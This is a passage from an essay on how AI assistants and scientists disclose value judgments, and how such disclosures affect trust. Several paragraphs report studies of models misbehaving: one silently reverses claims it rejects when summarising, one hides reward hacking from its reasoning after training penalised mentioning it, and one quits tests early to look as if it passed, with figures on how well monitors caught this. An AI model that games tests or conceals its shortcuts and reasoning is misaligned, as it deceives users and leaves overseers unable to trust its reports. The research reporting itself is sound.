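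The most relevant evidence for value disclosure comes from decisions in which a model weighs considerations. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job interviews, loans and university admissions. They changed one detail of an application at a time and looked for details that affected the decision without appearing among the model's reasons. In one example, two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, and approved the other, arguing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same level of debt.

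Across 2,500 applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. The effect is small, and the 95% confidence interval included zero for about a third of the hidden influences that Arcuschin and colleagues detected across all models. But the example shows how a framing choice can hide a value judgment. Both explanations mention a real consideration and sound reasonable. An applicant who read either one would learn how the model weighed debt this time, but not that it had weighed the same debt differently for someone else.

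Models can report their own weighting with some accuracy. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers had models decide on behalf of various characters, such as choosing between two cereals for Jean Valjean. They calculated from the choices how heavily each model weighted each attribute, then asked it to report those weights. GPT-4o's reports correlated with the calculated weights at 0.46. Training it to report its weights for other characters raised the correlation to 0.71. Squaring these correlations shows that the reports accounted for about 21% of the variation in the weights before training and 50% after. Reports this accurate are useful, but a threshold reported with the same accuracy could still be far off in any given case.

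It is unclear whether such reports involve introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reexamined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show models detecting their own internal states. In the first, models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' internal activity, but simple classifiers given only the input did just as well. In the second, models had to detect when researchers had tampered with that activity. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt's wording pushed the model toward a concept, and four open models often reported tampering in those trials too. The paper concludes that there isn't yet enough evidence that models monitor themselves.

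If an assistant says it calls products safe below 2%, and it does, the statement is useful even if the model didn't arrive at it by introspection. But a model that infers its reasons from the question, as an outsider would, will tend to give the reasons an outsider would expect. It will do worst at reporting the influences nobody expects, such as religion in a loan application, which users most need to hear about.

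### Training a model to keep quiet

Training can also make a model less likely to disclose what it is doing. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked models to summarize documents that were identical except for their central claim, which the model either accepted or rejected. A faithful summary reports the claim as written, with a separate disclaimer if the model disagrees. All the models were less faithful when they rejected the claim. The gap was 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points when they summarized without first writing out their reasoning.

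Zahraei and colleagues compared versions of one open model, Tulu-3 70B, before and after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Before this training, the model faithfully summarized 90.9% of the documents that made unsafe or socially sensitive claims it rejected, compared with 36.3% afterwards. Summaries that reversed the claim without telling the reader rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while visible hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. They suspect that the training pairs penalized passing on an objectionable claim much more than misreporting a source.

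Most people wouldn't object to a model's reluctance to spread dangerous falsehoods. The problem is that this model reversed the claim without telling the user. A user who asked for a summary of a report on the bottle's chemical could believe that the report found the opposite of what it did. Preference training doesn't have to produce this silence, since other models handled disagreement more openly. On the same kind of document, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 46.6% of cases and silently reversed the claim in 1.3%, and Gemma 3 27B added a separate disclaimer in 24.4%.

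In one case, training accidentally made a model less likely to mention its own shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) reproduces in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for reward hacking also reached the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

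If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those signs, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

The run concerned shortcuts on tasks, and nobody has shown that the same thing happens with value judgments, but a developer could easily make the same mistake with them. Suppose users dislike reading that an assistant put price ahead of health, and rate those answers poorly. The developer trains the assistant on these ratings, hoping it will learn to put health first. But the assistant could also improve its ratings by still putting price first and no longer saying so, which may well be easier to learn.

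A model's written reasoning can be useful evidence even when it is incomplete. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes OpenAI research on an AI that quit tests early to look as if it had passed. A monitor given only the AI's actions caught 60% of these cases, and one also given its reasoning caught 95%. So a questionable influence that appears in a model's reasoning is worth following up, though the absence of any mention is much weaker evidence that there wasn't one.

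### Checking the account against behavior

A stated reason often implies a prediction that anyone can test. If an assistant won't call a bottle safe because nobody has studied low doses, giving it a low-dose study with reassuring results should affect its answer. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran tests of this kind on small open models. One model had to pick the film whose director died later, and it ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because the film's profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence giving a year of death, the model switched to that film.

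In one set of three models, cases where the missing fact changed the model's answer but an irrelevant sentence did not were about 3.6 times as common as the reverse. The effect was not statistically significant in a second set of models. In about 32% of specific complaints about a missing fact, the profile already contained that fact. Stronger models may do better, but a user who reads a single explanation can't tell whether it is a bad one.

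Thresholds are easier to check, and the check doesn't depend on the model's ability to describe itself accurately. A tester could give the assistant descriptions of 100 invented products that differ only in estimated risk, and find the risk level at which its replies switch from "safe" to a warning. If the developer's document and the assistant both state a threshold of 2% but the switch comes at 5%, readers should use 5% when they interpret its answers. Framing has no single switching point, but the tester could ask about a bottle, then add that it is for a baby and see whether the reply still opens with the price.

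## How people rate a scientist who states personal values

Even an accurate disclosure could backfire if readers think less of whoever makes it. Researchers have tested this mostly with disclosures by human scientists, in short online experiments. One of the most direct tests involved a chemical used in plastic bottles.

In *Values in environmental research*, Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) asked Americans to judge Dr. Riley Spence, a fictional scientist who studies chemicals in consumer products. The chemical in the study was bisphenol A (BPA), which can interfere with hormones. Real experts disagree about its safety. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration declared BPA safe, while the government's National Toxicology Program expressed concern about the amounts people were already exposed to.

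The researchers ran two experiments on consecutive days in September 2015, recruiting participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The 494 people who completed the first experiment began by saying whether they would rather promote economic growth or protect public health when the two conflict. About 63% chose health. The participants then read that Spence had just given a talk on BPA in Washington, and saw its final slide.

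The slide had six versions (a 3 by 2 design). Spence stated that economic growth should be a top national priority in two versions, stated that public health should be in another two, and stated no values in the last two. In one version of each pair, Spence concluded that BPA harms people, and in the other, that it does not. Each person saw one version, chosen at random, so differences in the average ratings should come from the slides.

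Participants rated Spence on two seven-point scales. One averaged ratings on seven adjectives, including competent, honest and trustworthy. The other averaged how far people trusted Spence to do seven things, such as reporting all sides of BPA research fairly to Congress. Two of those things were to draw conclusions independently of political values and to consider studies that don't match those values. People who have just read Spence's political values have an obvious reason to rate Spence lower on both, so the trust scale may somewhat exaggerate how much disclosure damages trust.

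### What the statements cost Dr. Spence

Both statements lowered Spence's ratings compared with stating no values. Putting growth first lowered them by 0.89 points on the trust scale and 0.75 on the adjective scale, while putting health first lowered them by 0.46 and 0.31. Spence's conclusion affected trust more than either statement did. People trusted Spence 1.33 points more when Spence concluded that BPA causes harm than when Spence concluded that it doesn't.

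Elliott and colleagues then looked separately at participants who favored growth and those who favored health. The table shows the change in trust when Spence states a priority, compared with when Spence reaches the same conclusion without stating one. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Participants favor | Spence puts first | Spence concludes BPA is harmful | Spence concludes BPA is not harmful |
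|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Growth | +0.10 | −1.01* |
| Growth | Health | −0.42 | −0.47 |
| Health | Growth | −0.67* | −1.64* |
| Health | Health | −0.92* | −0.19 |

A scientist who puts growth first might be expected to find BPA harmless, and one who puts health first to find it harmful. Where Spence's conclusion fit the stated priority in this way, trust fell significantly in three of the four cases, and by about 1.0 point on a simple average of all four. Where the conclusion went against the priority, trust fell significantly in only one case, and the average fall was about 0.3. Even participants who shared Spence's priority trusted Spence less when the conclusion fit it, but not when it went the other way. (One sentence in the paper's discussion has this backwards, but the tables are clear.)

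The likely explanation is that people suspect wishful thinking when a scientist's conclusion matches what the scientist wants. They have less reason to suspect it when a scientist who would like BPA to be harmless reports that it is harmful. But the groups were small, with only about 30 growth-favoring participants for each slide, and Elliott and colleagues call their results exploratory.

In the second experiment, which 482 new participants completed, Spence recommended either stronger or weaker regulation of BPA instead of assessing the science. People might mind stated values less here, because a policy recommendation has to rest on values. Trust fell by 0.27 points when Spence stated a health priority, which was not a significant drop, and by 1.05 points when Spence stated a growth priority. Only participants who favored health trusted Spence significantly less. Their trust fell by 1.96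 points if Spence wanted weaker regulation and by 0.92 points if Spence wanted stronger regulation. Participants who shared Spence's priority did not trust Spence significantly less in any version.

There is little evidence that people forgive values in policy advice but not in science. The health statement lowered the scientist's ratings less in the second experiment than in the first (0.27 against 0.46), but the difference is well within the margin of error, and the growth statement lowered them slightly more.

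No group in either experiment rated Spence significantly higher for stating values, even when its members shared those values. The result disappointed Kevin Elliott, who had argued alongside Resnik for more openness. He and his colleagues still think that scientists may have an ethical duty to be open, but that they should be prepared to lose credibility.

### A larger replication

The finding became the main experimental evidence for a transparency penalty, a fall in perceived trustworthiness caused by the act of disclosing. In *Values disclosures and trust in science*, Hicks and Lobato (2022) repeated the first experiment in October 2021 with 988 US adults, twice as many as before. They recruited participants through Prolific, another paid survey site, and balanced the sample by age, sex and race. Participants saw the same slides and rated the scientist on an established questionnaire about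 experts, which uses 14 pairs of words such as "competent–incompetent". Hicks and Lobato again averaged the ratings to a score from 1 to 7.

Hicks and Lobato found little sign of a penalty for stating values. Doing so lowered Spence's rating by 0.12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.28 to a gain of 0.04, compared with a loss of 0.52 points when they analyzed the 2015 data in the same way. The effect of Spence's conclusion was almost the same in both datasets. Participants gave Spence an average rating of 5.47 for concluding that BPA is harmful and 4.48 for concluding that it isn't. This difference was larger among participants who favored health.

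Ratings also depended on which value Spence stated, which the average of 0.12 does not show. Participants who read that Spence put health first gave ratings about 0.65 points higher than those who read that Spence put growth first. Equal numbers read each statement, so the averages work out to about 5.3 for health and 4.6 for growth, compared with 5.05 when Spence stated no value. Putting growth first therefore lowered Spence's rating by about 0.4 points, while putting health first raised it by about 0.2. That gain is small, and Hicks and Lobato report no separate test of it.

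The transparency penalty depends on which value the scientist discloses. An experiment that tested only the growth statement would have found a clear penalty in both 2015 and 2021, while one that tested only the health statement would have found a modest penalty in 2015 and perhaps a small bonus in 2021. This makes it hard to separate the effect of disclosure itself from people's reactions to the particular value disclosed.

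The drop in the penalty from 0.52 to 0.12 is larger than chance would usually produce. Hicks and Lobato suggest that during the COVID-19 pandemic people got used to scientists talking about protecting public health, so a statement that once seemed improper came to seem routine. That could explain why the health statement did better in 2021, but it doesn't explain as well why the growth statement also did somewhat better. The different survey site and questionnaire may have contributed too.

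### Why shared values seemed to matter

Elliott and colleagues had also concluded that stating values does more damage when the audience doesn't share them. The replication found no clear evidence of this. Participants who shared Spence's stated priority rated Spence 0.47 points higher than those who didn't, but the difference fell to about 0.1 (confidence interval −0.16 to 0.36) when Hicks and Lobato accounted for which priority Spence had stated. A small effect of sharing values is still possible.

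An invented example shows how the illusion arises. Suppose 100 people see a slide on which Spence puts health first, and all rate Spence 5.25. Another 100 see a slide on which Spence puts growth first, and all rate Spence 4.60. In each group, 80 people favor health and 20 favor growth, but nobody's rating depends on whether Spence agrees with them.

In the example, 100 people share Spence's priority: the 80 health-minded people who saw the health slide and the 20 growth-minded people who saw the growth slide. Their average rating is 5.12, compared with 4.73 for the other 100. Sharing Spence's priority seems to raise ratings by 0.39 points, although it had no effect on anyone's rating. The gap arises because most people in the example favor health, so those who agree with Spence mostly saw the health slide, which received higher ratings.

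The original analysis was open to this mistake because it tested each statement separately within small groups. Trust fell significantly whenever health-favoring participants read that Spence put growth first. If opposing values were the cause, trust should have fallen similarly when growth-favoring participants read that Spence put health first. In the first experiment, their trust fell by less than half a point, which was not significant. A general dislike of the growth statement would explain these results at least as well as a reaction to opposing values.

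The groups also differed in size. For the two conclusions, 90 and 94 participants favored growth, while 165 and 143 favored health. The same fall in trust could therefore be statistically significant among participants who favored health but not among those who favored growth, making the two groups appear to react differently. When Hicks and Lobato reanalyzed the 2015 data as a whole, Spence's stated priority had a significant effect of 0.41 points, while participants' sharing that priority had an effect of 0.29 points that was not quite significant.

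The replication has weaknesses too. Liberals outnumbered conservatives by more than two to one. The researchers also forgot to ask participants about their own priorities and had to contact them again weeks or months later, when 844 of the 988 answered. They report no test of whether a conclusion that goes against Spence's stated priority protects trust. The evidence for that finding, perhaps the most interesting in the original study, still comes from the small groups tested in 2015.

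### Motives, recommendations and independence

Scientists can also reveal their values by explaining why they do their work. In *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors*, Yang, Arpan and colleagues (2025) had 694 US adults read a first-person story by a medical scientist developing AI to diagnose rare diseases. The scientist emphasized helping others in one version, achievement in another, and no particular value in a third.

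SciCommBites' *Trust me, I'm a doctor*, a summary of the study, reports that the altruistic story raised ratings of the scientist's competence, benevolence, integrity and general trustworthiness, while the achievement story raised only ratings of competence. This is further evidence that the content of a disclosure matters and that disclosure can raise ratings as well as lower them. But most participants were white, female and liberal, so other audiences may react differently.

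Participants who saw the scientist as more benevolent also identified with the scientist more, and those who identified more tended to think AI diagnosis would benefit society. *Sharing stories about personal values builds trust and interest in science*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, recommends that scientists tell such stories. This may win trust, but liking a developer is not a good reason to believe in diagnostic software, because a kind motive is poor evidence that the software is accurate.

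Scientists also reveal values when they tell people what to do. Agley, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings*, randomly assigned 1,526 US adults to see one of two social media posts about a study of face masks and COVID-19. Both posts gave the study's findings, and one added the study's recommendation that everyone in the US start wearing masks immediately. The recommendation made no significant difference on any of five measures, though the researchers had expected it to reduce trust. One of the measures, trust in the information itself, averaged 5.11 out of 7 with the recommendation and 5.03 without. Given the size of the trial, the recommendation is unlikely to have lowered that score by much more than a tenth of a point.

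The recommendation may have made liberals trust the source slightly more and conservatives slightly less. This effect appeared on only one of the five measures and was barely significant, so it could easily be chance.

*The Communication of Value Judgements* (2022) compared how people in Switzerland rated climate scientists who recommended a way to reach an official goal with how they rated those who went further and criticized the goal itself. In one kind of tweet, the scientist called a higher carbon tax an effective way to limit climate change. In the other, the scientist argued that the internationally agreed climate goals were too weak and urged the government to raise the tax. In the first study, with 367 participants, the average ratings were 4.35 and 4.22 on a six-point scale, which is not a significant difference. A second study with 819 participants also found no significant difference.

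That is only partly reassuring for outspoken scientists. The researchers didn't check whether participants noticed the difference between the tweets, and they removed people whose ratings were far from the average, which could have hidden strong reactions in a minority. Every scientist in the comparison also recommended a policy, so the studies don't show how participants would have responded to scientists who kept to the facts.

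In both Swiss studies, people who already supported the recommended policy trusted the scientist much more. This resembles the shared-values effect, but participants came with their own views on carbon taxes, and supporters were probably already more willing to trust climate scientists.

Seyd, Hamm and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 3,000 people in Britain and the US in February 2022 for *‘Follow the science’*. People who thought scientists shared their views on COVID-19 lockdowns trusted scientists no more than people who thought scientists disagreed with them. Respondents did trust politicians more when they thought the politicians shared their views.

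The same survey included an experiment closer to real-life choices. About half of the respondents saw descriptions of two scientists at a time and chose which one they would trust more for reliable information about COVID-19. The descriptions varied in eight ways. High-quality rather than low-quality work raised a scientist's chance of being chosen by 27 percentage points. Being very concerned about ordinary people's lives raised it by 13 points, and publishing all data rather than none raised it by 10.

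Respondents chose scientists who ignored politicians' beliefs 61% of the time, and those who adjusted their decisions to fit those beliefs 40% of the time. But whether scientists balanced the evidence against the needs of business made no difference. So people don't seem to penalize every influence from outside science. They may distinguish between a scientist who considers other people's needs and one who gives in to people in power. The business result also seems to conflict with the poor ratings Spence received for putting economic growth first, though weighing the needs of business during a pandemic is a milder commitment than making growth a top national priority.

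Merely speaking out about an issue seems to have very little effect on how people rate a scientist. Younger-Khan, Weidmann and Oswald (2024), in *Consistent effects of science and scientist characteristics on public trust*, had 8,441 people in ten countries each read four short news items about invented discoveries. Some items described the scientist as outspoken about the issue in public and often discussing it on social media. Participants rated these scientists 0.028 points more honest on a four-point scale. With nearly 34,000 ratings, the difference was statistically significant, but it is less than 1% of the scale's range. The items did not indicate what the scientists stood for, so participants could not respond to their values.

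### From Dr. Spence to an AI assistant

Both BPA studies asked participants to rate Spence, but neither asked whether they now believed BPA was harmful. Hicks and Lobato expect that people who rate a scientist more favorably will usually be more likely to accept what the scientist says, but they suggest asking people directly whether they accept the claim or would support stricter regulation. They also suggest showing participants two experts who disagree, because people in a public controversy have to decide whom to believe. Agley and colleagues asked about trust in the information. Seyd and colleagues had participants choose between two scientists, but the scientists in each pair didn't disagree about any particular claim.

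The experiments also can't show whether trust became better placed. Spence's slide contained no data, so participants had almost no basis for judging whether Spence deserved their trust. A fall of 0.89 points would be a sensible correction if Spence's politics had distorted the conclusion, but a mistake if they hadn't. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to vary the quality of Spence's evidence as well as the disclosure.

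Participants couldn't backtrack from Spence's statement either, because Spence named a priority without showing how it had affected the conclusion. A statement such as "I call a chemical harmful if I think there is at least a 2% chance that it hurts people" would give them more information for doing so. None of these experiments tested a statement like that, and people might react to it quite differently.

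Still, some of the findings may carry over to AI assistants. The one most likely to do so is that ratings depend on which values are disclosed. Users would probably rate an assistant higher if it said it puts health ahead of cost than if it said the reverse, even if it gave the same answers about the bottle. A developer that wanted high trust ratings would then have a reason to advertise its popular value judgments and say little about the unpopular ones. Users most need to hear about the unpopular ones, because those are the judgments they are most likely to want to correct for.

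The preference for warnings might also carry over to AI assistants. If people rate an assistant as more trustworthy whenever it calls a product harmful, training on those ratings could make it warn more often, regardless of the evidence. But participants saw only one slide from Spence and lost nothing if Spence was wrong. People who use an assistant every day have to replace the bottles it warns them about, and they may get tired of false alarms.

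Stories about motives may not work as well for AI answers, since the altruistic story seems to have worked partly because readers identified with a person. Such a story is also weak evidence when a developer can attach it to every answer, as is a stock line about thresholds.

It is harder to guess how users would react when an assistant's answer goes against its stated priority. Going against a stated priority seemed to help Spence because people assume that a scientist who cares about growth would prefer to find BPA harmless. They may not think an assistant prefers any conclusion, but they can easily suspect that the company behind it does. If a shop's assistant says it favors the shop's own products and then recommends a competitor's bottle, users might reasonably take that as a sign of honesty. But the shop could also train the assistant to do this for cheap bottles, where a lost sale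 hardly matters, and to recommend the shop's own products for expensive refrigerators.

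## How a visible political allegiance affects credibility

Dr. Spence's slide listed public health as a priority but didn't mention a political party. Knowing that a scientist puts public health first tells people something about how that scientist might weigh the evidence on BPA. If they learn that the scientist is a Democrat, they may judge everything else about the scientist by that group membership, including skills unrelated to politics.

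Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, tested this with a deliberately meaningless task. American participants sorted colored shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps" and, between shapes, said whether they agreed with political statements. After each answer they saw the answer of one of four other participants, who were really computer programs. Two programs agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. In each pair, one program classified 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%, no better than chance. Participants got feedback on every shape, so they could learn which programs were good at the task.

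Participants noticed skill, but they also rated programs as more skilled for sharing their politics. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave a like-minded program that answered at random a skill rating of 69, and an accurate program with opposing politics a 63. When they later chose whose answer to see before settling on their own, they picked the like-minded random one 30% of the time and the accurate one with opposing politics 24%, even though they expected a bonus for doing well. A second sample gave the same results.

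Unlike the experiments on Spence, this one can show whether trust was well placed. The programs' politics had no connection with their accuracy, so anyone who used politics to judge skill was making a mistake. The effect may be smaller in everyday life, though, because Marks and colleagues based their main results on only the 97 of 154 participants who could reliably tell which programs resembled them.

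### Nature's endorsement of Biden

Before the 2020 US presidential election, the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden over Donald Trump. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) tested how learning about the endorsement affected people. In the summer of 2021, Zhang randomly assigned half of 4,260 US adults to read a summary of the endorsement, which criticized Trump's handling of the pandemic, and the other half to read about the journal's new visual design. The analysis covered the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Trump.

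Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* is well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and trust that it is unbiased by 0.63. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and 0.8 is usually considered a large effect.) Among Biden supporters, trust that *Nature* is well informed rose by only 0.11, and trust that it is unbiased didn't change significantly. In an audience split evenly between the two groups, trust that the journal is well informed would fall by about 0.37 standard deviations on average.

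*Nature*'s endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in US scientists in general. Their trust that scientists are well informed fell by 0.13 standard deviations, and their trust that scientists are unbiased fell by 0.16. These drops are roughly 15% to 25% as large as those for *Nature* itself. Zhang cautions that an endorsement by a less famous journal might not affect the reputation of scientists in general.

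Participants could also ask for articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID-19 variants, from one or more of *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic and news websites. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who hadn't read about the endorsement requested the *Nature* article, compared with about 23% of those who had. Biden supporters' requests didn't change significantly. The Delta variant was spreading at the time, so the information mattered. Trump supporters may have had some reason to suspect that editors who took sides over the pandemic would slant their coverage of vaccines, but they couldn't tell from the endorsement whether the article was accurate.

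The loss of trust also depended on whether people expected the endorsement. Before showing them anything, Zhang asked how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who thought it was not at all likely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. This suggests that people were learning something new about the journal and weren't just annoyed by a reminder of politics. Those who expected an endorsement had probably adjusted their trust already.

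The endorsement had little or no effect on what participants thought of the two candidates. The editors lost credibility with one camp and gained almost nothing in return. Zhang measured these effects only in the minutes after participants read the message.

### Scientists' political posts

Many scientists show their politics without endorsing anyone. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024) examined the Twitter posts of 97,737 US academics from 2016 to 2022 and found that 44% had taken a side at least once on abortion, climate action, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality, compared with 7% of ordinary US users.

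Next, 1,704 US adults rated the credibility of five invented scientists, each with a short Twitter biography and a real post. The biography and post made the scientist look like a strong or moderate Democrat, a strong or moderate Republican, or politically neutral. The table shows how credible people found each partisan scientist compared with the neutral one.

| Scientist appears to be | All respondents | Democratic respondents | Republican respondents |
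|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Democrat | −11% | About the same | −26% |
| Moderate Democrat | −7% | About the same | −16% |
| Moderate Republican | −9% | −18% | +3% |
| Strong Republican | −39% | −60% | −12% |

On average, scientists lost credibility steadily as their politics moved further from neutral in either direction, and the pattern held with 2,000 new respondents. But the average combines two quite different reactions. Democrats didn't mind Democratic scientists, and Republicans slightly preferred a moderate Republican to a neutral scientist. The neutral scientist was rated most credible on average mostly because neither party had a reason to rate that scientist lower.

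The much larger penalty for strong Republicans is harder to interpret because the posts differed in topic as well as in party, so people may have disliked the particular post the strong Republican shared. Alabrese and colleagues also showed 135 journalists the biographies without any posts, and the gap remained, with a penalty of 33% for the strong Republican and 5% for the strong Democrat. However, 62% of these journalists were liberal.

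People can infer an economist's party from the topic of the research they share. In a further task, Alabrese and colleagues varied whether an economist shared politically charged research and whether the economist also signaled a political leaning. Republicans rated economists lower just for sharing research that clashed with Republican views, and lower still if the economists also signaled that they leaned left. Democrats rated economists higher for sharing research that fit Democratic views, but much lower if the economists also signaled that they leaned right.

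In *Public perception of scientists* (Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum, 2023), 1,005 US adults compared pairs of invented scientists in March 2020 and picked one to advise their local government. Half of the adults, chosen at random, also saw each scientist's party. This group preferred independents overall. Democrats liked Democratic and independent scientists about equally, while Republicans favored only Republicans. People who saw the party also gave less weight to the scientist's field and workplace, which are better clues to expertise.

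Party mattered less when Sonmez and colleagues asked only how qualified each scientist was. Zhang found the opposite for *Nature*, whose reputation for knowledge suffered more than its reputation for impartiality. This may be because Trump supporters already doubted the journal's impartiality more than its knowledge, so their opinion of its impartiality had less room to fall.

### Why speaking out can cost nothing

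In a ten-country experiment, Younger-Khan and colleagues found that public activism made scientists seem very slightly more honest and made people slightly more willing to let their research influence policy. The researchers had expected activism to reduce trust. It made no significant difference to how competent or responsible the scientists seemed, or to how trustworthy people found the research. In Singapore, activism raised trust in the scientists. It raised trust in their research in Turkey but lowered it in Poland, and had no significant effect in the other seven countries, including the US.

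This result conflicts with the others less than it seems to, because the researchers avoided polarized topics. One of their fictional scientists had found a way to store heat in bricks. Political parties don't take sides on this technology, so speaking out about it didn't reveal a political allegiance. Such a scientist probably seems enthusiastic about the work, while an endorsement gives a very different impression.

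Zhang attributes the differences to how far scientists go in their advocacy. On Donner's scale of advocacy, urging people to vote for a candidate is close to the most extreme form, and supporting a specific policy is milder. This explanation fits an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, in which climate scientists who advocated policies lost little or no credibility, except when they supported nuclear power. It also fits the Swiss studies of scientists who criticized official climate goals.

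But the strength of the advocacy can't be the whole explanation, because Republicans marked down even moderate Democrats, and Democrats marked down moderate Republicans, while neither reacted the same way to moderates on their own side. A better explanation is that a source loses credibility when readers can tell it is on a different side from their own, and loses more if they had expected it to stay out of politics. The BPA experiments fit this only loosely. "Economic growth first" may have sounded Republican to some participants, but those who shared that priority didn't clearly rate Spence higher for it.

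### When both parties use the same AI

A company whose assistant answers questions for everyone has more to lose from a visible political allegiance than a scientist, who can get by with an audience that leans one way. Users may see a political side in the assistant's answers even if the company never declares one. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) describes a study in which 10,007 Americans compared unlabeled answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people judged nearly all the models' answers to be left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived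 slant, especially among Republicans.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how taking sides affects people's approval of AI answers. They collected 200 questions based on Reddit posts about 20 divisive issues, such as gun control and abortion, and asked 7,434 Americans whether they approved of AI answers to them. Participants didn't know which model had written an answer. Some answers were the models' ordinary responses. For others, the researchers had GPT 5.4 argue for one side, argue for the other, or give each side a short paragraph. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

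| Answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Taking a side loses an AI answer more approval than it gains, much as it did for *Nature*. Compared with the balanced answer, an answer that argues for one side gains 0.06 points of approval among people who agree with it and loses 0.21 among those who don't. Grok's scores are nearly even, but only because it leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others, and neither side liked its answers much.

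Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from both sides while keeping their approval levels as equal as possible. The balanced answer came closest to this on 60% of the issues. It did worse where people thought the other side didn't deserve a hearing. On abortion, for example, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. An answer could also win both sides' approval without deserving their trust, by leaving out a fact that embarrasses them both.

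If a company said that its assistant leans left, conservatives could correct for this when they ask about taxes, which is the purpose of disclosure. But the experiments on shapes and on *Nature* suggest that many would also discount what the assistant says about a plastic bottle, where its politics may make no difference. If the company instead said that the assistant calls products safe when the chance of harm is below 2%, users could correct for that threshold without being told which party to associate with the assistant.

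People may still use answers from an assistant with opposing politics if they listen to it. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, built a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot, each drawing on news outlets that shared its leaning. In their first experiment, 412 Americans rated their trust in political headlines, discussed them with both chatbots and rated them again. When the chatbots were correct, trust in true headlines rose by 0.93 points on a five-point scale, and trust in false ones fell by 0.78.

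The chatbot's politics made little difference to these changes in trust. The main exception was true headlines unwelcome to a person's side, which gained less trust when the chatbot also seemed politically distant. Explicit warnings of slant may have a larger effect, since *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that they make a model less persuasive. People followed both chatbots even when the verdict was wrong. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by 0.96 points, about as much as it rose when the verdict was right.

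Politics mattered much more when people could choose their chatbot. In a second experiment with 293 people, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Participants in the first experiment had to talk to both, but people outside an experiment can avoid the other side's assistant entirely, just as many Trump supporters skipped the *Nature* article.

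This sorting could change what companies gain by taking sides. Given the approval scores above, a one-sided assistant gets higher average approval than a balanced one only if more than about 78% of its users are on its side (0.21 divided by 0.27). Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives choose between two assistants in the proportions that He and colleagues found. The left-leaning assistant gets 89 liberals and 36 conservatives, so 71% of its users are on its side, and it would still gain approval by becoming balanced. The right-leaning one gets 64 conservatives and 11 liberals, so 85% are on its side, and it would lose approval by becoming balanced. This estimate is rough because the figures come from two studies and leave out moderates, but a company might start out with good reasons to be neutral and lose them as its users sort themselves by party.

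## How openness can lower trust that is deserved

Openness can lower trust in scientists even when they take no political side. It shows people more of ordinary scientific practice, which can look like misconduct to those with the wrong idea of how science works. In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), John argued, partly on these grounds, that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent.

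John starts from the fact that most people can't check what experts tell them. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, reconstructs the reasoning, which runs roughly like this:

1. People who take a scientific body's word make two assumptions. One is that the body works properly, so that the best explanation for its claim is that the claim met scientific standards. The other is that they should believe claims that meet those standards.
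2. People who reject climate science usually accept scientific standards but doubt that climate scientists follow them. They think politics or money explains what the scientists say.
3. To judge whether a scientific body works properly, people compare what they see of it with their own idea of good science, which is often wrong.
4. Openness shows them practices that are normal in science but clash with that idea.
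5. They conclude that the body isn't working properly, and stop believing claims that do meet the standards.

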